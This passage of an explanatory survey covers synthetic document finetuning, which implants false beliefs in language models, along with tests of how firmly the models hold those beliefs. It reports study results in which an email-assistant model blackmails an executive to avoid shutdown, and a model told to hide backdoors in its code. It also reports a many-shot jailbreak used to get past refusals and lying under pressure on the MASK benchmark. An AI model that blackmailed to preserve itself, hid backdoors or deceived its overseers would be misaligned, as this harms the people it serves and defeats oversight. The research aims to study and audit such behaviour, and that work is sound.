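The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. The prompted model immediately said that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment, while the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers also showed each model its earlier answer, said it came from a different model, and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model identified the error and added that 59% of voters had opposed the amendment. The SDF model raised a muddled objection about the six-week ban and again said that the amendment had passed.

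The likely explanation is that a prompt leaves the stored belief in place. When a question assumes the new claim, a prompted model can answer as if the claim were true, so the prompt's effect carries over well to code, advice and estimates. When told to say what is really true, the prompted model answers from its stored knowledge instead. After SDF, the same instruction produces the implanted claim, because the weights now favour it.

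To test whether synthetic document finetuning (SDF) had only taught a model to pretend more persistently, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did so on ordinary questions but often stopped when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. It also tended to give the true answer in scenarios where a false one would cause real harm. The SDF model kept to the false version much more often in these scenarios, at least for subtle falsehoods and earlier events. This is good evidence that the SDF model wasn't merely pretending, and a reason to be careful about where to use such a model.

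The debates were a weaker test than they sound. In the published Kansas debate with the SDF model, the opponent kept asking how such a narrow vote could have such immediate legal effects, but never gave the real result. But the SDF models often gave up the implanted belief when a simulated web search returned a full description of what had really happened.

For most classes of fact, however, a search result supporting the false version changed the unmodified model's answers about as often as one supporting the true version changed the SDF model's. An implanted belief can therefore be as firm as ordinary knowledge and still be overturned by a single web page. A developer who wants an agent with internet access to keep a false belief would also have to control what the agent reads.

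### Longer reasoning and larger models

Slocum and colleagues found that more reasoning, which might help a model notice the contradictions, did not consistently weaken implanted beliefs. They implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and asked it to examine them critically. They varied the number of reasoning steps, the depth of analysis, the time the model was supposed to spend and the exact number of tokens.

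The model changed sides partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, it noted that recipes commonly recommend 350°F for cakes and still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their deeply held beliefs. They limited the reasoning to about 1,200 tokens because Qwen3-32B began to repeat itself after that. Models in late 2026 can work productively for far longer, so the result may not hold for them.

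Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the facts implanted by SDF at least as much as smaller ones. The researchers also fine-tuned the GPT-4.1 models, the most capable they tested, on synthetic conversations instead of documents. The largest GPT-4.1 model showed especially strong belief.

### What the documents need

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out which features mattered. Diversity had the clearest effect on how well the model applied the claim beyond direct questions. They kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. The paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse when the model had to use the claim in other tasks. Repetition seems to be enough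 to make a model state a claim, but variety helps it connect the claim to other things.

Consistency also mattered more than realism. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had not been given the universe context, so revision was partly correcting inconsistencies in the drafts. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

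Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent reliability of a claim's source made almost no difference to the strength of the resulting belief, whether they attributed the claim to a well-known institution, an invented one or none at all.

The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false parts. Both versions weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. When asked, the models could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy, but they still learned the claims.

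A human reader would normally discount a document with such a warning. The result supports Hase and colleagues' suspicion that a few training steps have little to do with weighing evidence. Slocum and colleagues did block the beliefs in one variation, where they trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer believed them. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

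### Why the inverse cube law stays fragile

The best predictor of success was how plausible the false claim was to the model before training. Slocum and colleagues measured this by giving the model two-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to the false option. That probability explained about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most of their tests. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor.

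Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their hardest test, they showed the model descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely to be real. Scores fell steadily as the implanted claims became less plausible. After training on the inverse cube law, Haiku used it to solve a physics problem, but when shown both laws side by side, it identified the inverse square law as correct. Llama 3.3 70B was similarly inconsistent, as the previous section described.

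To solve a physics problem, the model needs a formula, and recent training has made the false one easy to recall. When it compares the two laws, it probably also draws on what it has read about orbits, tides and Newton, nearly all of which fits the real law. Forty thousand documents are a small amount of text by comparison. A plausible falsehood about a golfer's contract contradicts far less of what the model has read.

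The effect of the number of documents is consistent with this explanation. For most claims, belief appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By then, belief in the more plausible claims was already high, but belief in egregious ones kept rising with more documents. The researchers also reduced the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same. Belief in the more plausible claims did not fall, but for one egregious claim, the rate of belief on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%.

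Wang and colleagues built a honeypot by training a model on synthetic documents which falsely claimed that human reviewers skip any code below a comment such as "ignore below". They then told the model to hide backdoors (secret ways in) in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added the comment, which in principle would make its backdoors easy to find. Yet when it saw the true and false descriptions together, it nearly always recognised the claim as false. A belief can therefore influence a model's actions even if the model rejects it on reflection. However, training on synthetic documents wasn't necessary here, because putting the claim in the prompt also worked.

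In one test, beliefs implanted with SDF held up well under attack. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false information about four dangerous topics, including how to make the poison ricin. They then used a prompt with 400 examples of harmful answers to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false information. This shows that the false information takes priority over the true information, which the model may still retain.

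### One model for any fact

Ordinary SDF needs a new round of training for each fact or set of facts, which is slow for an auditor who wants to try many. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with the tagged prompts introduced earlier. To train Qwen3-8B, they generated about 10,000 false facts across 31 subjects, with several hundred documents for most of them. Additional examples with true facts, irrelevant facts or an empty tag taught the model to use the tag only when it was relevant.

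The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts the model hadn't trained on, the paper reports that this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each further tenfold increase added about 0.1. The early gain may be somewhat smaller, because the paper elsewhere gives a rate of about 0.54 for 100 facts.

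The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from FEVER and RippleEdits, the rate was lower but still rose with the number of training facts, from about 0.16 with 100 to about 0.6 with 4,000.

A model trained on 1,025 facts nearly matched models trained with ordinary synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on causal implications and Fermi estimates, except for events after its original training data ended. It cited the prompt much more often than ordinary SDF models in practical tasks, and it was easier to talk out of its beliefs. In one test, when a user told the model twice that it was wrong, it kept to the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original Qwen3-8B.

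Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag, even in the model's written reasoning. This raised the belief rate to 55%. But the reward closely matches the definition of the belief rate, so the model may have learned to hide where a fact came from without believing it any more strongly. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

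The results for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, are discouraging. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time. But it was mostly following the tag openly, since it acted on the fact without citing the prompt in no more than 20% of cases.

The method also brought no clear benefit in a trial alignment audit, a search for bad behaviour in a model. In the scenario, an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers tested whether the model would use the affair to blackmail the executive, and whether telling it that the situation was real would change its behaviour. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B after both stages of training.

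| Where the prompt said the situation was real | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 of 120 |
| In the tag | 8 of 120 |
| In the ordinary system prompt | 13 of 120 |
| In the user's message | 20 of 120 |

These differences are too small to show a clear effect. Without any added fact, the trained model said it was in a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little suspicion to remove. The training had also changed the model's behaviour, which is a more serious problem for auditors. The untrained model resorted to blackmail in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained one in 33 of 240. An auditor would therefore learn little from testing the trained model about how the original behaves when it believes a situation is real.

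### Does deceiving models damage trust?

A developer who uses SDF to implant a false belief has deceived the model. Wang and colleagues raised two concerns about this. The first is that current models often express discomfort at being taught false information, and it is an open question whether they have preferences that deserve moral consideration. The second is that models may stop trusting what developers tell them if they come to expect developers to alter their beliefs. A developer might, for example, want to offer a misaligned model a deal in return for revealing its aims, and would need the model to believe the offer.

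Critics of the technique object in particular to putting lies into fine-tuning. Models already have to cope with errors and propaganda in pre-training text and with users who lie. But fine-tuning is one of the most direct ways a developer can guide a model. If fine-tuning is also unreliable, a model may have no reason to trust anything its developer tells it.

Wang and colleagues recommend caution about using SDF outside research. If a developer uses it on a widely deployed model, they suggest telling the model that it has undergone SDF, without necessarily revealing which facts are false, and announcing the decision publicly. Supporters of disclosure compare this to a virology teacher who warns students on the first day that the course contains some deliberate errors, meant to frustrate anyone planning to build a weapon. The students could still trust the teacher about everything else. Critics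 answer that such a warning confirms the developer is willing to lie during training, and that a model might then doubt much more than virology.

Telling a model about SDF doesn't seem to make the technique less effective, at least in the models tested so far. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining SDF before implanting false facts, and the model believed those facts no less strongly. Putting the article in the prompt of a model that had already undergone SDF made no difference either. But these experiments measured only belief in the implanted facts, not whether the models trusted their developers less on other subjects.

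Limiting the technique to research would mean deceiving fewer copies of a model, and less depends on those copies' trust. But the boundary between research and deployment is hard to maintain because researchers try to make their tests look like real use. A deployed model that knows this might suspect it is being tested and doubt an honest statement from its developer. Supporters of research use acknowledge this risk but point out that researchers already tell models many false things in tests.

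Developers can also use SDF without implanting falsehoods. As one step in aligning its Claude models, Anthropic trains them on synthetic documents that fit Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The objection about deception is much weaker here, since a developer could tell the model what the documents are for without defeating their purpose.

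## How can anyone tell whether the belief itself has changed?

After training on synthetic documents, Llama 3.3 70B answers that Kansas voters approved the 2022 abortion amendment. It may believe the claim, it may be playing the part of someone who does, or training may have tied those words to that question. A direct question can't distinguish these explanations because they all predict the same answer, but their predictions differ more on other tests.

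| Test | If the model believes the claim | If it is playing a role | If it has only learned the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Gives the claim | Gives the claim | Gives the claim |
| Set a task that depends on the claim without stating it | Uses the claim | Uses the claim | Uses the old fact |
| Tell it to drop any pretence | Keeps the claim | Returns to the old fact | May keep the claim |
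| Make the false answer dangerous for the user | Keeps the claim | Often returns to the old fact | May keep the claim |

These are only tendencies, because a model may stay in a role after a user tells it to stop, or give up a claim it believes because a user objects. Researchers therefore also look at activations, but then they have to work out what the activations mean.

### Three views of belief

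On Dennett's view, a system believes something if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. If such predictions work across enough situations, there is no further question of whether the model "really" believes that vipers are vertebrates.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) think behaviour is a good guide to what people believe but a poor guide to what language models believe. An economist can offer a person bets for real money to find out how likely they think an event is, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. In 2024 models also did little besides produce text, though they now work as agents on long tasks, which gives researchers more behaviour to study. Researchers can, however, read and alter every activation in a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation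 of truth, a way the model marks statements as true or false and uses those marks in producing text. They propose four standards for such a representation, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right where the model should know the answer. | "Paris is in France" counts as true. |
| Coherence | The marks fit together and survive rewording. | If "A viper is a vertebrate" counts as true, "A viper is not a vertebrate" counts as false. |
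| Uniformity | One method of reading the marks works across subjects. | The method works for snakes, cities and numbers. |
| Use | The model relies on the marks. | Changing the mark for "A viper is a vertebrate" changes what the model writes about vipers. |

Researchers can use accuracy as a standard even when studying false beliefs, because they first find the representation using statements that the model almost certainly judges correctly, then use it to read beliefs that may be wrong.

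On the third view, a model simulates many speakers with different beliefs. For example, a simulated assistant says that the Earth orbits the Sun, while a simulated Aristotle says that the Sun orbits the Earth. The question of what the model believes therefore has no answer unless we specify the speaker.

Some sceptics hold that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Evolution selected for reproduction, and people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Whether models also track the truth because it helps them predict the next word is an empirical question.

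### Predicting one answer from another

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests the behavioural view experimentally. If a model has a belief about an uncertain event, then a single number representing its degree of belief should predict how it answers many different questions about that event.

They used three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases, and the models answered 16 prompts about each case. For three of the prompts, the models estimated how likely the event was, in numbers or on a five-point scale. For the other 13, they made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient.

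Twelve of those decisions came in matching sets. A model might be told that it should act if the probability is at least one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't. An agent that maximises the expected result would make the same decision in all three cases.

Let $z$ be the degree of belief, between 0 and 1. The probability that the model answers "yes" to decision $j$ is

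$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$. For a threshold of one third, $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$ should be $\operatorname{logit}(1/3) = -\ln 2$, or about −0.69. The larger $\beta_j$ is, the more consistently the model applies its threshold. For example, a model with a threshold of one third should act when its degree of belief is 0.5, and it does so 67% of the time when $\beta_j = 1$ and 97% of the time when $\beta_j = 5$.

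Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when the predictions put every pair of cases in the right order. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate on a setting and a style of decision that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Replacing $z$ with two numbers did not detectably improve the predictions.

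In the best models, the answer to "How likely is this?" had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra.

The experiment also shows that a model's belief depends partly on its weights and partly on the particular conversation, which matters when judging what an edit has changed. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

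This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful term for strong models, at least for one-off decisions about uncertain events. It is weaker evidence about edits, because Smolin and Wilder didn't test edited models, and a model that played a role consistently would also give answers that fit a single degree of belief. Still, a developer could apply the method before and after an edit to see whether the new degree of belief explains both the model's decisions and its stated probability.

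### What a truth probe reads

A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates whether a statement is true. A researcher runs many true and false statements through the model and records the activation vector $h$ at one layer, usually at the last word. A linear probe then learns a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

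is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The probe never sees the text, and the model's weights don't change.

The probe may learn something that is only correlated with truth in its training examples. Suppose activations had only two numbers, one for how well the main words of a statement go together and one for whether it contains "not".

| Statement | Activation | True? | Probe trained on the first two rows |
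|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth orbits the Sun | (1, 0) | Yes | True |
| The Earth orbits the Moon | (−1, 0) | No | False |
| The Earth does not orbit the Sun | (1, 1) | No | True |
| The Earth does not orbit the Moon | (−1, 1) | Yes | False |

A probe trained on the first two statements relies on the first number, so it gets both negated statements wrong. More examples wouldn't help, because no straight line separates the true statements from the false ones. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the two numbers into a value that tracks truth more closely.

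Real probes have failed in this way. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks as probes on LLaMA 30B. Depending on the layer, the probes classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly but only 37–41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

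Researchers can add negations to a probe's training data, but other properties that correlate with truth are harder to rule out. To train the probe, they need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and most of those are also widely believed, easy to check online and written in the style of an encyclopedia. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and score just as well.

Even an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of someone who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his advice. The predictions are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle, but he believes the opposite and invests accordingly. To show that a model uses the information a probe has found, researchers have to change the corresponding activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

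### Probing implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 general-knowledge questions, and checked that it worked on other sets of simple statements. They then turned questions about each implanted fact into two statements, one with the false answer and one with the true answer. An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false.

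Most facts implanted by SDF passed, except the egregious ones. Most facts that the researchers had only placed in a prompt also passed, even though the model often gave those up as soon as someone challenged it. Passing this test therefore can't show that a belief will last. The probe may be detecting what the model treats as true in the current conversation.

In a stricter, adversarial test, the researchers looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths, rather than checking whether implanted facts look true to an ordinary probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not trained it on. They trained a linear probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic.

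The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ends, and three of the five false events dated earlier. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can't distinguish these from genuine knowledge. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because a probe trained on more topics might find a direction that this one missed.

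The model may still have believed the facts the probe caught, because a probe can use any difference, including one left by the training process. A person may remember that a fact came from a tabloid and still believe it, and somebody who could read that memory could pick out the fact. The researchers included true implanted facts to avoid mistaking a trace of training for disbelief, since a probe that detected only synthetic training would wrongly flag the true facts too. When they left these out, the probe caught more of the earlier events, but it still missed some of them and all the later ones.

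The control doesn't remove every such difference, because documents about false facts may differ from documents about true ones. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into interpretable features and found some for truth and falsehood, but also some that respond to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal a text is. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have identified some false facts because the documents presented them as surprising.

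A capable model that knows about SDF might still notice these traces and infer that the associated facts are false, even if it had believed them until then.

### When a role changes the reading

Role-play can also change a probe's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed too, so it had partly learned which answer was appropriate in the conversation.

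The researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day examples so that it would track the facts whether the conversation called for true or false answers. The retrained probe stayed accurate on general science questions during longer conversations. But in a conversation where the model spoke of the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god, the probe's readings for questions about chakras reversed, even though another model had written the script and Gemma had only processed it.

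In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched whenever Gemma switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play, since a real change of mind would be unlikely to reverse every time the speaker changed. The readings changed much less after a story that was openly fiction. The effect was small in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma and strongest in the largest, so it may matter more for frontier models.

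Role-play doesn't always have this effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing 15 historical characters on false claims that people of the time accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". On the paper's scale for the probe's readings, 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Prompting a model to play Darwin made it sound like Darwin but hardly moved these readings.

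The researchers also compared three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. Persona fine-tuning uses 300 example answers given in character. Open Character Training is more thorough. It teaches the model a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. The third is fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave harmfully in many other areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. To test belief, the researchers presented a false claim as the model's own statement and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

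| Training | Shift toward "true" on the probe | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable because, for emergent misalignment, the probe figure covers false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the other two percentages cover a wider mix. But the table shows that behaviour and probe results can differ. Open Character Training made the model defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but shifted the probe result less than half as much.

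The two measures did agree to some extent on individual claims. After persona fine-tuning, the model defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those with scores one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so a probe score is a weak predictor of whether the model will defend a given claim.

The challenge is also a rough test of belief. The model with emergent misalignment defended ordinary true statements only 35% of the time, though it presumably still believed the ones it failed to defend. A low score for an implanted claim is therefore weak evidence of disbelief unless the same model more often defends things it does know.

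Role-play changed the readings much more for Lampinen and colleagues than for Sturgeon and colleagues, and it isn't clear why. They used different models and probes, and one likely reason is that the claims were explicit in the chakra conversation, whereas a prompt to play Darwin mostly describes Darwin. Slocum and colleagues also used prompts that argued for a specific claim, and their ordinary probe classified those claims as true. If this explanation is right, a probe is least reliable as a measure of stored belief when the claim itself is in the conversation.

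### Looking for signs of doubt

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of doubt in the activations instead of training a probe to recognise truth. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations partway through a model into words. For each layer $\ell$, it uses a matrix $J_\ell$ that approximates how a change in the activation $h_\ell$ would affect the final layer. The score for each word in the vocabulary is then

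$$\text{scores} = U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

where $U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to choose its next word, and "norm" is its usual rescaling. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. The idea is that a model repeating something it takes to be false may register this internally without writing it.

The original Qwen3-8B showed many words for falsehood when its prompt contained false facts. A model trained with SDF on one false fact showed few of these words for that fact but many for other false facts, so the training hadn't simply removed them. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to accept facts in a tag showed no more of these words for a false tagged fact than for a true one.

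This is evidence that the trained model wasn't privately rejecting the fact, but a lack of doubt is weaker evidence than a sign of belief. An actor absorbed in a part may not be thinking "this is false" either. The lens could also miss doubt if training changed how the model represents it, because the researchers fitted the lens to the original model.

The reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model for nearly the same thing the belief rate measures, and the researchers warn that training against a measure makes it harder to trust. The lens readings weren't part of the reward, so they remain more informative, and they still showed little sign of doubt after this stage. They would lose this advantage if developers rewarded models for low readings or kept only the training methods that produced them.

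### No answer key

We can check a thermometer in boiling water because we already know the water's temperature. Checking a measure of belief in the same way would require cases where we already know what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such cases. Their paper is about deception, but the same problem applies to belief, because a statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. Truth probes have this problem too. They are trained on statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is in France", and researchers have to assume that the model's beliefs match the labels.

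One of their examples comes from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. The model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents. It knows of a security incident, and the president asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing a novel. MASK counts the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation. After MASK scenarios, when they told the model it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

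Other prompts seem to change the belief itself. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept to this identity even when questioned. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest. They think it less likely that the model was only following instructions, because it gave up less plausible characters more easily. But Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned prompted beliefs about the world when challenged. This may be because a model has less reason to doubt a plausible claim about its own name than a claim about gravity.

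If a model writes in its reasoning that it will give a false answer on purpose, we can be fairly sure that it doesn't believe the answer. But models don't always write down what drives their answers, so the absence of such a statement proves little. A measure that researchers had checked only against written admissions might also miss every case where the model gave a false answer on purpose without saying so in its reasoning.

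Researchers can still use pretence as a partial check on a test of belief, because a model that has only been told to pretend a claim is true shouldn't pass a good one. An independent replication of Wang and colleagues' SDF experiments tried this on Llama 3.3 70B, with a false claim about honey spoiling. The model fine-tuned on 10,000 documents scored between roughly 48% and 78% on their four main measures of belief. The original model, when told to pretend, scored 100% on all four. Its scores barely changed when it was also told to question its beliefs.

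The replication then tried a case where pretending to believe a false claim could hurt someone. The new claim was that bleach is a good sports drink, and the questions came from users who clearly planned to drink it undiluted. A model that was only playing along should have warned them, while one that believed the claim would have had no reason to. The fine-tuned model did not stand out as expected, possibly because it hadn't learned the claim well.

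The test also assumes that models won't cause harm while playing a role, but DeepSeek's R1 model produced harmful answers in one scenario even when the prompt included a note that the scenario was fiction.

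## Can the strength, spread and duration of a new belief be set?

Developers can push a model toward a new belief, but nobody has shown how to set its confidence in that belief to a chosen level. Developers also have only rough control over which related beliefs change. How long a belief will last is especially hard to judge, because a belief can pass every test and still fail to guide what the model learns later.

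### Aiming for 70%

Suppose a developer wants a model to be 70% confident in a disputed claim. The model could assert the claim flatly in 70% of its answers, or it could give a probability of 70% every time and act accordingly. Only the second is a graded belief in Smolin and Wilder's sense. A model with that belief should take an action that requires 50% confidence in the claim, but not one that requires 80%.

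Ordinary training can in principle produce the first pattern. Suppose a sentence about the claim ends in "true" in 70% of the training documents and in "false" in the rest. If the model gives "true" the probability $p$, its average loss on that word is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. But documents that assert a claim usually differ in style or subject from those that deny it. The model may learn which documents assert the claim without becoming unsure about it. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on such a mixture and then checked whether its decisions fit a confidence of 70%.

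The closest evidence is in *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, which applied SDF to Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The three false target claims were that cake batter needs frozen butter (among other bad baking advice), that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and that the results of calculations depend on where you are. A truth probe scored each statement between 0 and 1 before and after training. Related claims are those that a target claim makes more likely but does not prove.

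| Model and claim | Documents | Target claim | Related claims | Negations of related claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cakes | 40,000 | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| 3B, mathematics | 80,000 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| 8B, cakes | 40,000 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
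| 8B, mathematics | 80,000 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The reading for the target rose every time, to between 0.47 and 0.99. The number of documents also varied by claim, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the number of documents and how much from the claim.

The size of the change also depended on the model's prior. Related claims that started low rose the most, and negations that started high fell the most. The rank correlation between starting point and change was −0.67 for related claims and −0.39 for negations. The study concludes that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since a statement at 0.95 has almost no room to rise, but unrelated control statements showed no such trend. The result is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that implausible claims are harder to implant, because a claim can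 rise a lot and still end low. In the 8B model, the reading for the cake advice rose by 0.38 but ended below 0.5.

I wouldn't treat these readings as probabilities that a developer could target. Before any training, the 3B model already had a reading of 0.68 for the claim that mathematics depends on location. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but after training, the average readings for related claims and their negations add up to between 0.80 and 1.25.

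Other work on the number of training documents measures how often a model asserts a claim, which isn't the same as how confident it is. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on 40 tagged false facts, then tested it on new tagged facts. The model used the new fact without citing the prompt in 21% of responses after training on one document per fact, 28% after 100 documents per fact and 32% after 500.

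Repetition also matters. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) fixed the amount of training at about 20.5 million tokens and found, in several of their experiments, that three passes over a smaller set of documents changed the model's behaviour more than one pass over a set three times as large. Variety still matters, as Slocum and colleagues found, and even the smaller set probably contained about 3,000 different documents.

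### Which neighbouring beliefs move

In the 3B model, the readings for related claims (for example, that schools had updated their science curricula) rose in all three experiments, most for cakes. In the 8B model, they rose only for mathematics. For cakes, they hardly moved even though the target reading rose sharply. Each average covers only 20 statements, so the smaller changes may be noise.

A model can also learn a claim without using it. Højmark and Scheurer found that models often recalled implanted facts when asked directly but did not use them in practical tasks. To make the facts more prominent, they dropped the marker in front of each document and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages. They also wrote documents closer to the task. For a test about rewriting TypeScript code, a document about how regulators want TypeScript services written is more likely to work than a general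 statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming, which might have no effect.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on fewer documents, or adding more unrelated text, made the implanted subject less prominent in the model's activations but also affected how far the model adopted the false fact. A developer who changes these settings to limit a belief's spread may therefore change its strength too.

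The form of the training may matter more than the amount. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training a model on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed its sentiment on direct questions, but not on loosely related questions or in practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views carried over to a separate task measuring gender bias. Stating a belief in conversation may spread it further than presenting it as fact in documents, though the two experiments also covered different subjects.

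### Telling real things from invented ones

Training on a single false fact can weaken a model's general ability to tell what exists. Sutradhar and Roger measured this on Qwen3-8B with a test that Nutter and colleagues designed in 2026. They asked the model whether a named thing was real or fictional and began its answer with "It is". For each name $e$, they then computed

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

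The names included famous fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, and 24 that the researchers made up, such as a mineral called "orrenite". They paired each name with a real thing of the same kind, such as orrenite with olivine. The table gives the average $p(e)$. The SDF row averages over 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact.

| Model | Real things paired with inventions | New inventions | Famous fiction |
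|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| SDF on one fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.063 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.009 |

After SDF, the gap between real things and new inventions fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The entire drop came from the model accepting more inventions, as it was no more doubtful about real things. Its scores on three standard ability tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

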